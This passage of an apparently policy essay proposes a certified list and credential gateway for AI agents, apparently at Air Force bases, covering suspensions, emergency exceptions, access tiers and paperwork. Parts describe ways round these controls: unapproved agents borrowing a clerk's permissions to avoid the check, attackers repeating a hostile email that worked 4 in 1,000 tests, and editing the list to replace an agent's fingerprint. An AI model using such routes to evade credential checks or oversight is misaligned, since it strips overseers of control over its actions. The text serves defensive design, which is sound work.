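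The missing fields are mostly those that only an approver can fill in. A supplier can describe its tool but can't authorize a squadron to use it. A sensible list would take its technical fields from CycloneDX or a similar format, so that software could fill them in, and add its own fields for the approval.

### Enforcing the list

Under the nuclear rules, people have to consult the list because a loading truck cannot check its own status. A scheduler could check the list for one agent, perhaps at the start of each shift. But if someone connected the email reader at noon, the scheduler would not notice until the next morning. Checking more often would soon become impossible. Pentagon personnel ran their new agents in 1.1 million sessions within five weeks, and each session may include several tool calls.

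Software can do the checking instead. *Response to Consultation*, which Erik P submitted to the Financial Stability Board, describes one version of this idea. The Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had asked for comments on how banks should adopt AI. The submission includes a proposal that Erik P first sent to NIST in January 2026. The proposal is one person's suggestion, not Board policy, and Erik P has filed provisional patent applications in the same area.

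The proposal's basic rule is "no credential, no action". A credential is much like Zhou's certificate, which lapses when an agent's tools change, but it also names the people responsible for the agent, and its hash covers the whole configuration. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools. For the maintenance agent, a request to send a message would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks the gateway to send a message and presents its credential.
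2. The gateway verifies the agent's identity and confirms that nobody has revoked it.
3. It checks the credential's issuer, dates and permitted actions, and compares the hash with the agent's current configuration.
4. If everything matches, it issues a token, which is a short-lived permission for this one request. Otherwise it refuses and records the reason.
5. The message tool checks the token and sends the message, and the gateway signs a receipt.

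If someone connected the email reader at noon, the agent's next request would fail at step 3. Each receipt contains a hash of the one before it, so deleting a receipt from the middle of the series would leave a visible break. An investigator could later determine which configuration sent a message and who was responsible for it.

For an entry that covers a range, the gateway would have to compare the hash of each part with the permitted values instead of checking a single hash. It would then have to apply any rule about tools that must not be enabled together.

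Erik P also sets out rules for when the gateway can't reach the service that reports whether a credential is still valid. Financial and irreversible actions should stop. Small, reversible actions may continue for a while on the last known status. A machine that moves should lose the ability to move but keep its sensors running. Under these rules, the maintenance agent could keep drafting orders during an outage, since a scheduler can delete a draft, but it could not send messages, because nobody can reliably recall them.

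The submission lists tests that such a gateway should pass but gives no results. In the draft format, the hash covers an attestation, which is a statement about the agent's parts. If the agent's owner wrote the statement and nobody compared it with the running software, the gateway would confirm only that the statement had not changed. The software that computes the hash therefore has to inspect the parts themselves.

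Credentials also don't stop an agent that borrows a person's access. If a clerk installs an unapproved agent on an office computer and its tools run with the clerk's permissions, the parts database may not be able to distinguish the agent's requests from the clerk's. *Detecting Shadow AI* studied software that looks for unapproved agents by searching for their configuration files and other signs. The version tested read only the files in a user's profile, so it missed tool servers declared inside a particular project. An office would probably need both credentials for its most important systems and searches for agents that avoid the credential check.

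The gateway can enforce only some of the fields. It can check the model's certificate, the tools and the permissions, and it could refuse a scheduler who had not passed the course or stop at the fortieth draft of the day. But it can't check whether the scheduler read any of the 40 drafts, or whether the transport aircraft in a request will carry patients tomorrow. People would still have to read those parts of the entry.

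### Suspension and emergency exceptions

The Air Force can impose a restriction faster than it can lift one, and the same rule would suit agents. Anyone responsible for a part should be able to suspend its record at once if the part appears dangerous. Lifting the suspension should require evidence, such as test results showing that a corrected version has passed the relevant tests.

With credentials, a suspension would take effect without anyone reading a notice, though not instantly. If the gateway updated its copy of the list every 10 minutes and issued tokens that lasted 5 minutes, a suspended agent could keep acting for up to 15 minutes. Shorter times would reduce this delay but put more load on the list's servers and make outages more disruptive.

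A suspension can itself do harm. If thousands of agents used version 4.1 of Model M, suspending it would stop them all within the same 15 minutes. If the fault affects only messages, the approver should be able to choose a milder step, such as blocking messages but allowing drafts. Squadrons would also need to practice planning maintenance without the agent. The scaffold should keep a suspended agent's notes and logs, because an investigator may need them.

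Some emergencies will justify using an agent outside its entry. If an earthquake cut the base off from its usual suppliers, the squadron might want the agent to write to civilian companies. An official could allow outside messages for 72 hours, provided that the scheduler approved each one and nobody connected the email reader or the repair records. The gateway would need a temporary credential for that exact configuration, because switching the gateway off instead would remove every other limit too.

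The list should show such an agent as "Exception", with the name of the official and the time the exception ends. If it showed "Certified", people might later assume a laboratory had tested the configuration. An exception that an office keeps renewing amounts to an unapproved configuration, so a second renewal should require a review.

In its nuclear instruction, the Department of the Air Force puts a tier number after unit-level requirements to show which authority can waive them. An agent list could do the same. For example, a squadron commander might waive the daily limit on drafts for a busy weekend, but only the certifying office could allow an untested tool.

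### Who may read the list

An open list would be more useful. Other bases could see that 017-A existed and avoid building their own version, suppliers could find out that someone had suspended their tool, and outside researchers could notice weak evidence. But a full entry would also help an attacker.

An attacker would learn from entry 017-A which model to practice on, which database field leads to the model, and which two addresses the agent can write to. Entry 017-B would be worse, because it shows that one kind of hostile email worked 4 times in 1,000, so the attacker could plan to send several hundred. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the MITRE ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems already lists discovering an agent's configuration as a technique adversaries use.

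Keeping an agent's configuration secret offers limited protection. Someone who has broken into a computer on the base may be able to read the configuration files, and the weaknesses of a popular model become public anyway. An agent should not be certified if its safety depends on nobody knowing its tools. Secrecy is still worthwhile because it makes an attacker work to discover the configuration.

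A practical compromise would give different readers different parts of the entry:

| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| The public | The certifying offices, their general rules, and the number of entries with each status |
| Offices on the network | The agent's purpose, status, expiry and certifying authority |
| The agent's operators | Also its permitted uses and restrictions |
| Approvers, investigators and the gateway | The whole entry, including test failures |

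A2A has a simple form of this, since an agent can offer a fuller card to callers who have logged in. The plans for CycloneDX 2.0 also include an interface through which a program can send a single query about a product and get the answer without receiving the whole file. A gateway at another base could check whether 017-A was still certified and receive only a yes or no.

A list that published only fingerprints could still reveal which configurations were certified. If an office built its agents from well-known parts with standard permissions, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 18,432 possible configurations in under a second and see which ones were on the list. Adding a long secret number to each configuration before computing its fingerprint would prevent this.

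Write access to the list needs more protection than read access. MITRE's catalog also includes modifying an agent's configuration. An attacker who could also edit the list could connect a new tool and replace the old fingerprint with the new one, and the gateway would approve the result. Two people should therefore have to sign each change, and the database should keep every earlier version of an entry.

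### False confidence and paperwork

A list may make people feel safer than they are. The scheduler may see the word "Certified" and stop reading drafts carefully, even though the agent chose the wrong part in 9 of 3,000 tests. At 40 drafts a day, that rate would produce a wrong part about every eight days. Putting the error rate next to the status would remind the scheduler that some drafts contain mistakes.

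The entries may also be incomplete, and adding fields does not fix that. The new baseline for software inventories raised the number of required fields from 7 to 17. But the title of TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* indicates that the baseline includes no way to check whether an inventory is complete. An agent's owner could likewise fill in all 14 fields correctly and still omit the fourth tool.

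Random inspections are a good remedy because they compare entries with running agents. If 10% of the entries were wrong, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector would need access to the agent itself, because rereading the owner's declaration would only repeat the mistake.

The objection about paperwork is strongest for simple agents. If owners spent half an hour on each entry, documenting the Pentagon's first 103,000 agents would take as much work as 25 people do in a year, mostly to describe simple drafting tools. Staff would probably copy entries from one another, spreading errors.

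Most of these agents don't need their own entries. The nuclear list has a blanket certification for items that meet stated specifications. An agent list could have one for any agent that uses the platform's standard model, reads only what its user supplies, and produces text for that user to check. The platform could test these conditions automatically. An agent would need a full entry only when it gained a tool that could change a record, send a message, or read text from outsiders.

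For the agents that remain, software could fill in most of the technical fields, and the owner would write the rest. Some of that writing is useful in itself, because an owner filling in an evidence field might discover before an accident that the agent kept no usable record of what it did. Dutta and Moharir scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the logs and other records of each of the 13 agents they described. Coding agents did best, with an average of only 35 points out of 100.
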